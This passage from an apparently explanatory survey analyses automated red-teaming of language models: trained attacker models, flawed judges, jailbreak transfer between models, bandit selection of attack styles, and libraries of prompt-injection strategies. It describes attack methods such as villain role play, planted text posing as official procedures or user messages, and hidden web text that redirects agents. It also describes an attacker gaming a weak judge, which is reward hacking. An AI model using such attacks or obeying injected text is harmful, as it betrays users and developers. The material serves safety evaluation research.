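Some of these successes may come from the judge's mistakes rather than the target's weakness. In an early experiment at NVIDIA, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker to make its target write malicious software, with a detector program as the judge. The detector checked only whether the reply contained code, because no simple program can determine whether code is malicious. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes. The target often replied with some code, which earned the attacker its reward whether or not the code was malicious.

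Clustering these attacks would produce a large, coherent group with a high success rate. This group would look like a weakness in the target, though many of the target's replies might be acceptable. The problem largely went away when the team switched to written rubrics. Even then, the attacker's instructions included a suggested method of disguise each time, so some of the variety in its attacks came from the researchers rather than from training.

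The later attackers also did much better by the standard they had trained on. The best one succeeded 85% of the time on familiar goals when a model applied the rubrics, compared with 34% for the untrained attacker. On new goals with detectors as judges, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained attacker. Both the goals and the judges had changed, so the smaller gain can't be attributed entirely to the change of judge.

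The judge in Tava's runs was more sophisticated than a search for code, but it can still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges, including the HarmBench classifier, with human labels on more than 6,000 replies. On a subset balanced so that half the replies were harmful, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the many obvious refusals, so this result doesn't mean that the judges are wrong about half of all replies. But an attacker in training is rewarded for the kind of reply that a judge flags, so errors on these replies matter most.

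*A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes two ways attacks can benefit from a judge's errors. An attack method that tries thousands of variations will eventually draw a harmless reply that the judge mistakenly flags as harmful. A method that uses the judge's score to improve its attacks, such as reinforcement learning, can also learn what causes the mistakes.

Fiction could plausibly cause such mistakes, because a story about a crime can sound alarming without containing anything useful to a criminal. AdvGRPO's reward formula would have encouraged this, since a completely harmless reply that matched the goal perfectly and was as detailed as possible would have scored 10 × (0 + 10)/200, or 0.5 out of 1.

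There is also evidence that the judge is not the whole explanation. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge and tested with the HarmBench classifier, and the attacks still succeeded. Tava trained with the HarmBench classifier, gave the attacker no strategy to follow, and saw hypothetical framing increase too. Fiction did well with two judges and two targets. But the two judges may make the same mistake about stories, and both studies used the same attacker model, which may be especially good at writing them.

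Tava proposes a human audit that could settle much of this, but has not carried it out. People could read replies that the judge flagged, without knowing which strategy produced each one. If the judge is wrong equally often for each strategy, its mistakes can't explain why one does better. With about 400 replies from each of two strategies, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points in the judge's error rate.

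## Transluce's investigators: making each new attacker find a different strategy

Microsoft's attackers earned reward only for success, and each narrowed to a few strategies. One remedy is to train several attackers in turn and penalise each for writing what the earlier ones would have written. Li and colleagues tried this in February 2025, partly at Transluce, a non-profit research lab that builds tools for examining AI models. They call their attackers investigators because the same method can search for false statements or strange behaviour as well as harmful answers. Both the attackers and their main target were based on Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

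### Working backwards from a response

The attacker receives a response and has to write a prompt that makes the target produce it. Getting a response from a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt for a given response, so the researchers made training data by giving the target ordinary prompts and recording its responses. They then trained the attacker to predict each prompt from its response. This supervised attacker wrote prompts on the right subject, but the target often gave a different response from the one specified.

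The researchers next trained the attacker with direct preference optimization. The attacker writes several prompts for one response, and the researchers score each prompt by how likely the target is to give that response. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write the higher-scoring prompt in each pair. Even a prompt that almost never works gets a usable score, provided the researchers can calculate the target's output probabilities. Microsoft's attackers, by contrast, learned nothing from a goal if all their attempts failed.

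The attacker from this step is round 1. For each later round, the researchers went back to the supervised attacker and repeated the preference training with a different score:

log p_m(y|x) − λ log p_prev(x|y).

p_m(y|x) is the target's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and p_prev(x|y) is the average probability with which the earlier attackers would write x for that response. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, if the earlier attackers were a million times as likely to write prompt A as prompt B, A earns the same score as B only if it makes the response 1,000 times as likely. Each new attacker is then added to the average, and the final attacker is a mixture of all the rounds. This is a form of the Frank–Wolfe method, published in 1956, which repeatedly solves a simplified problem and averages the new solution with the old ones.

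Beutel and colleagues rewarded an attack for differing from earlier attacks on the same goal. The Frank–Wolfe penalty also covers attacks that an earlier attacker would probably have written but never did. However, the penalty depends on an attack's wording rather than its strategy. If the earlier attacker has narrowed to a few wordings, it gives almost no probability to any others, so a paraphrase can escape the penalty. Li and colleagues found that after 15 steps of preference training, some attackers were too narrow to be useful as penalties. They instead used copies saved after two steps, which had much the same strategy but more variety.

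### An attacker as an answer to "what came before?"

The whole procedure aims to maximise one quantity, averaged over responses and over the attacker's prompts:

E[log p_m(y|x)] + β₁ H(p) + β₂ E[log p_m(x)].

The first term measures success. The second is the attacker's entropy, H(p) = −E[log p(x|y)], which is high when the attacker spreads its probability over many prompts. The third measures fluency, using the probability that the target model assigns to the prompt itself. This discourages the gibberish that some other attack methods produce.

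When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the three terms combine into the average of log(p_m(x) p_m(y|x) / p(x|y)). By Bayes' rule, p_m(x) p_m(y|x) equals p_m(y) p_m(x|y), so the objective becomes

log p_m(y) − KL(p(x|y) ‖ p_m(x|y)).

The attacker can't change the first part, so the best it can do is bring the divergence to zero. The ideal attacker therefore writes each prompt with the probability, under the target model, that the prompt came before the response.

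This would give an attack distribution an unusually clear meaning. If 60% of the ideal attacker's prompts used one strategy, then in text generated by the target, a prompt of that kind would precede this response 60% of the time. The formula for the ideal policy in the first section has the same form, but it uses the attacker's prompt probabilities from before training instead of the target's. When the attacker seeks an exact response, there is also no judge to fool, because the score is the probability the target assigns to that response.

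In their main test, Li and colleagues instead set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which makes a prompt's ideal share proportional to p_m(y|x)^(1/0.6) × p_m(x)^(0.1/0.6). Suppose an ordinary prompt is 1,000 times as common as an odd one, but the odd one makes the response 100 times as likely. With both weights at 1, the ideal attacker produces the ordinary prompt 10 times as often as the odd one. With the weights in the experiment, it produces the odd one about 680 times as often as the ordinary one. Its choices then show what works on the target, but very little about what usually causes the response. In practice, preference training also held each attacker close to the model it started from, so its starting data influenced the result.

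Even the ideal distribution would not show how often the failure happens, because it covers only cases where it does. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead fixes a distribution of prompts in advance and estimates the probability of a severe response under it. The researchers found that their estimates agreed closely with random sampling in tests where they could use both, but they did not check the method on much rarer failures. The estimate also applies only to the chosen distribution, which may not resemble what users type.

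### A test with known original prompts

To test the method on tasks that were known to have a solution, Li and colleagues had the target continue 4,096 passages of web text, then gave the attacker only the continuations. Every task had a solution because a real prompt had produced each continuation. The scores in the table are log-probabilities, so higher (closer to zero) is better.

| Attacker | Average score | Best attempt | Entropy | Typical strategy |
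|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 | Text on the same subject |
| Round 1 | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 | Repetition |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 | Facts listed in advance |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 | Natural continuation |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 | – |
| All rounds mixed | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 | – |

One continuation, about the red panda, began partway through the animal's measurements. The round 1 attacker wrote most of the passage almost word for word, so the target only had to copy it. The round 2 prompt listed the animal's names, size and weight, and the round 3 prompt was the start of a news story about red panda research. Although these last two prompts have different labels, both stop in the middle of giving the animal's length, where the continuation begins.

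The right answer shows that all of the responses actually arose as natural continuations. Yet rewarding success moved the attacker towards repetition, and natural continuation only became the typical strategy in round 3. The order in which the strategies were found therefore doesn't match how often each one causes the response in ordinary use. A developer who read only the round 1 prompts would learn that the target tends to copy text that has just appeared, as this kind of network generally does.

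A later strategy may also be weaker. The round 2 attacker did worse than the supervised attacker on both scores because the penalty pushed it away from the prompts that worked best. Although the mixture's average was lower than round 1's, its best attempts were better, which suggests that different responses need different prompts. The researchers continued to nine rounds but gained little after the fourth.

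An attacker can score well without recovering the original prompt. In a related test, where the response only had to satisfy a written description, the attacker's prompts scored slightly better than the originals (−0.70 against −0.77). The known originals would allow a stricter test of the Bayesian reading, because an attacker near the ideal should assign them about as much probability as the target does.

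### Harmful requests

For harmful requests, the researchers asked the attacker for prompts that would make the target begin a compliant answer, and used a judge to check whether the answer was harmful. The table shows the share of 50 test requests on which the best of 25 attacks succeeded.

| Attacker | Success rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42% | 0.333 |
| Round 1 | 98% | 0.299 |
| Round 2 | 88% | 0.287 |
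| Round 3 | 80% | 0.394 |
| Round 4 | 86% | 0.551 |
| All rounds mixed | 98% | 2.079 |

In the published examples, the supervised attacker and the attackers from rounds 1 and 2 all ask the target to play a villain. The attackers from rounds 3 and 4 instead ask for one short example of the forbidden material. The first penalty apparently changed the wording but not the strategy, and round 2's attacks were no more varied than round 1's.

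Entropy can also rise without any new strategy. In another experiment, the attacker had to make the target say an exact harmful sentence. Success stayed above 95% in all four rounds, while entropy rose from 0.107 to 1.697. Yet every published example tells the target to repeat the sentence. The later ones surround that instruction with duplicated and garbled words, which an earlier attacker would have been unlikely to write. As with rewards for distance between embeddings, someone has to read the attacks to notice that the strategy hasn't changed.

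Li and colleagues also trained attackers to make the target state common misconceptions. Given 25 attempts per misconception, the attackers from each of three rounds succeeded on about 84% or 85%. Pooling all 75 attempts raised this to 93%, which the researchers take as a sign that different strategies suit different misconceptions. But when the mixture of rounds was limited to 25 attempts, it succeeded on only 85.2%, compared with 84.9% for the best single round. Most of the increase to 93% may therefore come from making three times as many attempts.

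### Knowledge of the target or borrowed technique?

The researchers then tried the round 1 attacks on other models, all from 2024 and now long out of date. They also repeated the experiment with different data for the supervised step. The original data came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that includes attacks written by users. The replacement, UltraChat, consists entirely of machine-written conversations.

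| Target | Started from real conversations | Started from machine-written ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (used in training) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the system message | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the user's message | 16% | 8% |

A system message contains the instructions a developer places before a conversation. With only 50 requests, the drop from 16% to 8% means four fewer successes, which could easily be chance. The drops from 13 and 14 successes to none are much less likely to be chance, although the researchers trained only one attacker on each kind of data.

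The attacker didn't need human attacks to find weaknesses in Llama-3.1 8B, but it seems to have needed them for most of its success outside the Llama family. So much of what transferred was probably technique the attacker had learned from human attacks before it trained against the target. People had developed many of those attacks on earlier OpenAI models, so some success against GPT-4o isn't surprising. One published attack from the supervised attacker addresses its target, Llama, as ChatGPT.

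The attacks' transfer from Llama to Claude and GPT-4o may well reflect a shared weakness, but people had probably found that weakness before the attacker did. An analyst who saw only the left-hand column might credit the attacker with discovering it in Llama.

However, the two datasets differed in size, with about 110,000 training pairs from the real conversations and over a million from the machine-written ones, and in the length and style of their prompts. Removing only the attacks from WildChat would better isolate their effect. Testing the supervised attacker on Claude and GPT-4o before any preference training would also help. If it already succeeded about a quarter of the time, training against Llama added nothing that transferred to those models. The high success rates on Llama call for some caution too, because the researchers generated the 5,000 training requests by showing a model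 examples from the test set.

### Do models fail alike because they represent text alike?

The 88% success rate on the larger Llama model still needs an explanation, since no human-written attacks went into that attacker's supervised data. Related models may have similar weaknesses because they represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 known attack strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attacks, and collected ten responses per attack from each model. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1. An attack's strength was its average score, and an attack succeeded if its best response scored at least 0.5.

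To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's activations four-fifths of the way through the network. Within each model, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of every instruction, meaning the other instructions with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs found in both, divided by the number found in either. If every instruction has 50 of its 100 neighbours in common between the two models, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Using harmless instructions keeps the models' refusals out of the measurement.

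The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient for good transfer but not necessary. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues count 380 pairs, but they averaged the two directions of transfer, which leaves 190 distinct comparisons. Similar models tend to share training data and methods, any of which could make them vulnerable to the same attacks.

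The researchers therefore tried to change the similarity directly. They trained a student model for one pass on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. In the pair with the largest change, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which is equivalent to the two models sharing about 59 neighbours out of 100 instead of 44. In all three pairs tested, attacks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. So did new attacks optimised against the student.

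This is much better evidence of causation than the correlation, because the student never saw the teacher's response to a harmful request. But training on a model's answers changes more than one measure of similarity, and the student may have picked up other habits that affect which attacks work on it. The similarity also levelled off early in training, while transfer followed a different curve. A student trained on a third model's answers would be a useful comparison.

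Attacks on a model's internal representations behave differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) optimised a set of vectors, rather than words, and fed them straight into a model in front of the request. These attacks failed on other models, even ones whose vectors had the same length. The two results are compatible because the neighbour measure only captures which instructions lie close together. Two networks can place the same instructions close together while encoding them in completely different numbers.

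Models derived from the same network should have more in common. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained probes on the activations of a Llama 2 model to predict which attacks would also work on versions that others had fine-tuned from it. The predictions were right about 75% of the time or more, even for a version the probes had not been trained on.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much this common origin matters. They took 75 small models, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, and safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. They measured how often each of the 150 copies failed to refuse 3,212 attacks.

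| What the two models share | Correlation between their failures | Best attack template stays the best |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Only the safety training | 0.779 | – |

Which attacks worked depended much more on the training run than on the data. Even repeating a run with the same random seed on different hardware produced a model barely more similar to the original than one trained with a new seed. How often a model failed depended more on its data, which accounted for about half of the variation.

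This limits what someone diagnosing a target can learn from another model. A ranking of strategies found on one model may not hold for a second model that the same developer trained on the same data. Still, 0.779 is a high correlation. All the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and to fail under the strongest templates, so an attack can transfer just because it is strong. These models have only a billion parameters and may not behave like larger ones. Chang and colleagues have published their models, so others could check whether the neighbour measure of Angell and colleagues predicts which models fail alike.

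### Later investigators

Transluce's next investigators, in June 2025, looked for behaviour so rare that an attacker would almost never see it during training. The researchers had an altered version of the target, one that showed the behaviour more readily, write the responses. They then corrected the score for how likely the original target was to write the same thing. Let s(y) be the score of response y, p(y) its probability under the original target, and q(y) its probability under the altered one. Since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

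log Σ p(y) s(y) ≥ Σ q(y) [log s(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)].

The right-hand side is a lower limit on the original target's average score, on a log scale. The attacker can learn to raise this limit before the original target has shown the behaviour. Transluce calls its version the propensity bound. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce's investigators found open models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In September 2025, the lab trained investigators on 48 kinds of dangerous request at once.

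In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared the propensity bound with a simpler approach, in which the attacker trains against a series of targets that starts with a version that rarely refuses and ends with the original. When the attacker trained on a single goal, the simpler approach had the highest average success rate in all 12 combinations of goal and target, although three runs of one combination ranged from 13% to 44%. When the attacker trained on eight goals and was tested on 39 others, the propensity bound did better. Against Google's Gemma 4, the attacker trained with the propensity bound succeeded in 60% of attempts on the new goals, compared with 44% for the series of targets and 7% for training directly against the original.

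Burzyński and colleagues also read the successful attacks and found that attackers from separate runs, with different goals, often cast the target as an expert or teacher and presented the request as coursework or research. In one run, the attacks began as openly villainous scenarios, when the target refused almost nothing, and became more academic as its refusals returned. This suggests that the target's refusals helped select the strategy.

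The runs may also agree because all the attackers started from the same Qwen model. The researchers note that the roles resemble those in attacks people have shared online. Qwen's pretraining data may have included such attacks, and leaving them out of the later training data, as Li and colleagues did, would not remove their influence. The researchers also describe the strategies without counting them. Tava's three attackers would have looked similar on a quick reading too, and only counting showed how much they differed.

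## Attackers that name their strategies: choosing among styles and writing libraries

In the cases so far, someone had to name the strategies after the attacker had finished. At DeepMind this was done by reading clusters, and at Microsoft by matching attacks to the nearest description. Other attackers use named strategies from the start. Some choose a style for each attack from a fixed menu, and others write descriptions of what worked and keep them in a library. An analyst can see directly which named strategies such an attacker uses most, but still has to find out whether those names identify weaknesses in the target.

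### Learning which style to use

A multi-armed bandit is a learner that repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it doesn't know. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing a row of them has to try them all to learn which pays best, but every try on a poor machine costs money.

In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) used a bandit to choose among ten styles of attack, including slang, role play, misspellings and historical scenarios. For each style, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a language model. They rewarded each adapter for writing prompts that a safety classifier rated unsafe, without using a target model. After this training, the bandit chose an adapter for each attack, and a smaller version of the classifier scored the target's reply.

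Because the adapters are the same for every target, any difference in the bandit's choices between two targets must come from the targets' replies, the classifier or chance. Within one target, though, a style may still do well just because its adapter writes better attacks.

Ziakas and colleagues tried two rules for choosing. The ε-greedy rule picks the style with the best average score 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the style with the highest value of

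average score + √2 × √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of attacks so far and n is the number that used this style. The second term is large for styles the bandit has seldom tried, so it keeps going back to them. The table shows each rule's two favourite styles and their share of the attacks.

| Target | UCB | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Hypotheticals 17.2%, claims of authority 16.9% | Hypotheticals 75.7%, slang 10.4% |
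| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Historical scenarios 34.7%, role play 14.0% | Uncommon dialects 71.3%, hypotheticals 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Historical scenarios 22.7%, word play 11.2% | Uncommon dialects 45.6%, historical scenarios 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | Historical scenarios 23.7%, role play and word play 10.2% each | Slang 45.8%, historical scenarios 24.3% |

The same strategy ranks first under both rules only for Llama. Much of the apparent difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo comes from the difference between the rules. Ziakas and colleagues conclude that historical scenarios and role play affect GPT-4o most, while GPT-3.5 Turbo is more vulnerable to uncommon dialects and hypotheticals, but the first description matches the UCB results and the second matches the ε-greedy ones. Under UCB, historical scenarios rank first and role play second for both models, though role play ties with word play for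 GPT-4o.

Early luck can have a lasting effect on which style the ε-greedy rule chooses. Suppose slang succeeds on its first try and historical scenarios fail on theirs. Slang then has the highest success rate, and each other style gets only about 1% of the attacks, through random choice. The test had 104 requests with up to ten attempts each, so historical scenarios might be tried only about ten more times. For GPT-4o, seven of the ten styles each made up 3% or less of the attacks, which is too few attempts to judge them by.

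The UCB shares are more informative because that rule tries every style often, and they can give a rough estimate of how well the styles worked. Over a long run, the rule keeps the sum of the average score and the second term about equal for all styles, so a style with a smaller second term must have a higher average score. If the bandit made all 1,040 possible attacks on GPT-4o, the second term would be about 0.24 for historical scenarios and 0.43 for slang, which had a 7.3% share. Historical scenarios would then have succeeded about 19 percentage points more often. Yet the ε-greedy bandit used slang almost twice as often as historical scenarios on the same model. Running each rule several times would show how much of this disagreement is due to chance.

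It would be simpler to use every style equally often and compare the success rates. Ziakas and colleagues tried something similar on Llama, with one attempt per request. Attacks succeeded on 55.8% of requests when the trained adapters were picked at random and 58.7% when the bandit chose, a difference of three requests out of 104. If one style had been far better than the others, a bandit that learned to favour it should have gained much more. The bandit's advantage was larger with an untrained attacker (50.9% against 38.5%), so training may have made the styles more equally effective. In both cases, an attack counted as a success whenever the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases.

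### A menu with thousands of tactics

Ten styles may be too few to describe a target's weaknesses. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics gathered from the internet. Pairing each request with each tactic gives about 670 million combinations, too many to try individually.

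The researchers, at the bank Capital One, therefore used a contextual bandit, which predicts an option's reward from its features. It turns the request and the tactic into short embeddings and feeds them to a network with only 2,201 weights. For each attack, it considers 500 random combinations and estimates how likely each is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a random score from each estimate and picks the combination with the highest score. A language model writes the attack, and a classifier judges the reply. Success with one combination raises the estimates for similar ones, and the bandit is not allowed to reuse a successful combination.

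Zymet and colleagues trained a cautious bandit, which explored widely, and a bolder one, which concentrated on what had worked. They then tested each one on another target without further training. The last two columns compare the transferred bandit's success with that of a bandit trained on that target. "Gain kept" makes the same comparison after subtracting the success rate of random choice from both.

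| Move and version | Moved bandit | Trained on that target | Random choice | Success kept | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 to Mistral, cautious | 31.2% | 36.3% | 25.2% | 86% | 54% |
| Llama-3 to Mistral, bold | 55.5% | 56.7% | 25.2% | 98% | 96% |
| Mistral to Llama-3, cautious | 18.4% | 15.5% | 8.8% | 119% | 143% |
| Mistral to Llama-3, bold | 25.4% | 45.0% | 8.8% | 56% | 46% |

The cautious version's 86% looks less impressive given that random combinations already succeeded on Mistral a quarter of the time. All four comparisons are also biased toward the moved bandits. They had finished learning before the test began, while the rates in the third column are averages over 10,000 attacks, including early ones made when the bandit had learned very little. This probably helps explain how a moved bandit could beat one trained on the target.

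It is also unclear whether the bold version carried over knowledge of tactics. As it learned, it concentrated on certain subjects, especially medicine and health against Llama-3, but kept using a wide range of tactics. Against Mistral, it used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes, nearly as many as random choice. It may mostly have learned which harmful requests models will answer, or which answers the classifier will flag, since the same classifier judged both targets. But the count of tactics is weak evidence, because many of the 13,300 entries could be variations on one idea. When Zymet and colleagues clustered the cautious version's successful tactics against Llama-3, they found only nine families.

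Holding the requests fixed would separate the effect of the tactics from that of the subjects. The researchers did this on the HarmBench benchmark, where the bandit could choose only the tactic, and it succeeded on 93.4% of the requests for Llama-3. But it had up to 150 attempts at each request, and even a 2% chance per attempt would give at least one success about 95% of the time. The published comparison for this test doesn't include choosing tactics at random, so we can't tell from it how much the bandit's learning helped.

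### Writing a library from experience

An attacker that writes its own strategy descriptions isn't limited to the ones someone gave it. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built such a system for prompt injection, PIMiner. Its library starts with only a template. PIMiner then works through eight rounds, each pairing 20 tasks from one of two benchmarks with one of four targets from OpenAI and Anthropic.

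For each task, a language model called the router reads summaries of the stored strategies and retrieves up to three that seem to suit the task and the target. A second model, the attacker, proposes an attack and tests it. If the attack fails, the attacker writes an analysis of what went wrong and tries again, up to ten times. It can also consult a summary of earlier tasks from the same round.

At the end of the round, a third model, the digester, reads the logs. It sorts successful attacks by the mechanism that seems to have made them work, rather than by wording or subject. If an existing strategy covers an attack, the digester adds the attack to that strategy's file as an example and widens the description if necessary. Otherwise, it starts a new file. It also uses failed attacks to narrow a strategy's stated scope and record conditions in which the strategy is likely to fail. None of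 the models' weights change, so PIMiner keeps everything it learns in its notes.

The finished library contained seven strategies, two of which held about 80% of the examples. In one, with 50 examples, the planted text is presented as an official procedure that the agent has to follow. In the other, with 29, it is made to look like a new message from the user. Some strategies came mostly or entirely from attacks on one target. All eight examples of one strategy came from attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 18 of the 29 imitated user messages came from attacks on GPT-5-nano.

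These counts don't measure the strategies' strength. The attacker stops at its first success on a task, so the library doesn't show which other strategies would have worked. The router also favours strategies with a record of success, which gives them more chances to collect examples. Finally, the digester is instructed to prefer existing strategies to new ones, so it can file many later attacks under an early strategy with a broad description.

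*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop to attack AI agents that use websites. It hides text in a page's code to make an agent carry out the wrong version of its task, such as buying a different product. The attacker retrieves the ten stored strategies whose original tasks most resemble the new one. It randomly alters those with low scores and combines those with high scores, then writes an attack. A scorer gives 10 points if the agent's action exactly matches the attack's goal, and otherwise a language model awards 1 to 9 for partial progress. Another model summarises the attempt as a description or a short program and stores the summary with the attempt's score.

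With GPT-4o, the full system succeeded on 53.0% of tasks within ten attempts, compared with 29.9% without the summarising model and the library. Removing only the scorer, which also removed the step that alters and combines strategies, cut the rate to 35.1%. But when Zhang and colleagues stored full records of the agent's responses to make up for the missing scores, the rate recovered to 50.8%. An attacker can therefore gain a great deal from raw records without an explanation of them.

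### Libraries for other attackers and targets

If a library describes real weaknesses, it should help attackers that didn't write it. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving PIMiner's library, which Claude Opus 4.7 had written, to six attackers from other model families. They report that it helped attackers across this range. With Gemini 2.5 Flash attacking GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 0.14 to 0.52.

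This is a rise from 3 successes to 11 on only 21 test cases. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck alone, but the descriptions may not be the cause. Each strategy file also contains the full text of successful attacks, which the new attacker may have adapted. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving one attacker only the descriptions, another only the attacks, and a third the attacks with the wrong descriptions.

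The library also seems to help against new targets. On four models that PIMiner had not used while building it, the library and the summary of earlier tasks together raised the average success rate by 19.8% with one attacker and 17.8% with another. Removing either lowered the rate. PIMiner was generally successful, but against Claude Opus 4.5 its attacks worked on only one of 21 test cases from the same benchmark.

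Zhang and colleagues moved libraries between three models. The table shows success rates on 600 new tasks. In the first row, the attacker started with an empty library and filled it during the test.

| Library built with | Used with GPT-4o | Used with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Used with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 44.5% | 36.1% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 41.7% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7% | 44.9% | 20.8% |
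| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 38.2% | 24.0% |

Borrowed libraries added 10 or 11 points with GPT-4o but only about 2 with GPT-5, though Zhang and colleagues call the strategies highly transferable. With 600 tasks, a 2-point difference could easily be chance. Gemini and GPT-5 both did best with their own libraries, which suggests that some of the strategies in those libraries were specific to one model.

The experiment can't show whether the library was specific to the attacker or to the target, because the same model served as both in each run. The GPT-5 library came from GPT-5 attacking an agent running on GPT-5, and GPT-4o then used it to attack an agent running on GPT-4o. GPT-5's strategies may have worked well against the GPT-4o agent because the two targets share weaknesses, or because GPT-5 writes better notes. Changing the attacker and the target separately would settle this.

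### Training the strategy writer

PIMiner and Genesis learn by taking notes, while the trained attackers in the earlier cases learned by changing their weights. *AUTO-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by using reinforcement learning to train a model that writes strategies. The model writes a general instruction for rephrasing requests, without seeing any particular request. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, applies the instruction to a harmful request and sends the result to the target.

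Few strategies succeed at first, so the writer would seldom earn a reward. To make rewards more frequent, Liu and colleagues also sent each attack to a copy of the target with weakened safeguards. An attack earned 0 points if it failed on the weakened copy, 1 if it succeeded only on the copy, and 2 if it succeeded on both. The attempt ended early with a penalty if the strategy was too similar to earlier ones or if the rephrasing changed the request's meaning.

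The rephrasing model relies more on the written strategy in this design than it does with a PIMiner file, because it doesn't also receive a collection of past successes. Liu and colleagues judged each strategy by its success on requests kept out of training, rather than by its frequency. Against Vicuna 13B, an older open model, the best 100 strategies succeeded 55.4% of the time on average, compared with 17.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. These rates are probably too high for new requests, since the researchers define the best 100 as those that succeeded most often on the test requests themselves. A strategy's score also depends on whether the rephrasing model can carry it out.

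Liu and colleagues then defended each target against the strategies from the first round and attacked it again. On 10 of 16 targets, the second round's success rate was higher than the first's or less than one percentage point below it. The second-round rate for Vicuna 13B was 56.3%. Blocking the known strategies did little to stop the method from finding others. The new strategies may exploit the same weakness in a different way, as the later ring attacks did in Go, or the targets may have many separate weaknesses. Comparing the strategies from the two rounds would help show which explanation is right.

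Against R2D2, a model trained to resist attacks, the success rate rose from 12.5% to 41.8% after the defence. Unless the defence made R2D2 easier to attack, the writer's results must vary considerably between runs, so small changes on other targets mean little. Liu and colleagues also don't report testing strategies learned against one target on another, so we can't tell from their results whether a trained writer's strategies would transfer as PIMiner's did.

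### When a useful description is a poor explanation

A strategy's description can help an attacker without explaining why the target fails. One strategy in PIMiner's library is based on a single success against Claude Haiku 4.5. After several attacks that claimed some kind of authority failed, one that presented the harmful command as ordinary technical documentation succeeded. The strategy file attributes the success to the absence of any claim to authority. This is plausible, but the successful attack also differed from the earlier ones in other ways, and a target may respond differently to the same attack on another try. Sending the same attack many times with and without a claim to authority, and changing nothing else, would test the explanation.

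Broad labels cause a different problem because they can seem to explain success without predicting it. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. If a label fits 80 of the successes and 720 of the 900 failures, attacks with that label succeed 10% of the time, the same rate as attacks overall. A narrower label that fits 40 successes and 60 failures covers fewer successes, but attacks with it succeed 40% of the time. A library that stores only successful examples can't show this difference in success rates.

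PIMiner's notes on when each strategy should fail are useful here because they are predictions that could turn out to be wrong. But ordinary use seldom tests these predictions, because the router steers the attacker away from strategies that seem unsuited to a task. Researchers could deliberately use each strategy where it is expected to fail, and have a second model sort new attacks using only the descriptions. If a strategy worked where it was expected to fail, or the second model sorted the attacks differently, the description would need revision.

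A fixed list of styles may not include the target's real weakness. A bandit's shares always add up to 100%, so some style will come first even if none matters. Suppose a target fails mainly on long prompts, and the adapter for historical scenarios writes the longest ones. The bandit will favour historical scenarios, and a developer may train the target to handle those while long prompts in other styles still work. Including plain requests as an option would show whether any style helps, and comparing prompts of equal length from each style would expose this mistake.

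An attacker that writes freely may still miss strategies that a menu leaves out. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *STAR* that attackers that search by generating text directly tend to produce similar prompts and miss much of a target's range of weaknesses. A library built from such attacks would have the same gaps, and a new attacker that relied on it would probably share them.

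## OpenAI's GPT-Red: from a discovered attack to its cause in the target

An attacker can describe a strategy accurately in its notes without explaining why it works. Researchers have come closer to explaining one attack that OpenAI's GPT-Red discovered in training, in which planted text imitates the target's reasoning. A separate team devised the same attack by hand, measured its effect inside several target models, and varied the attack's features to see which ones mattered.

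### Training against many targets

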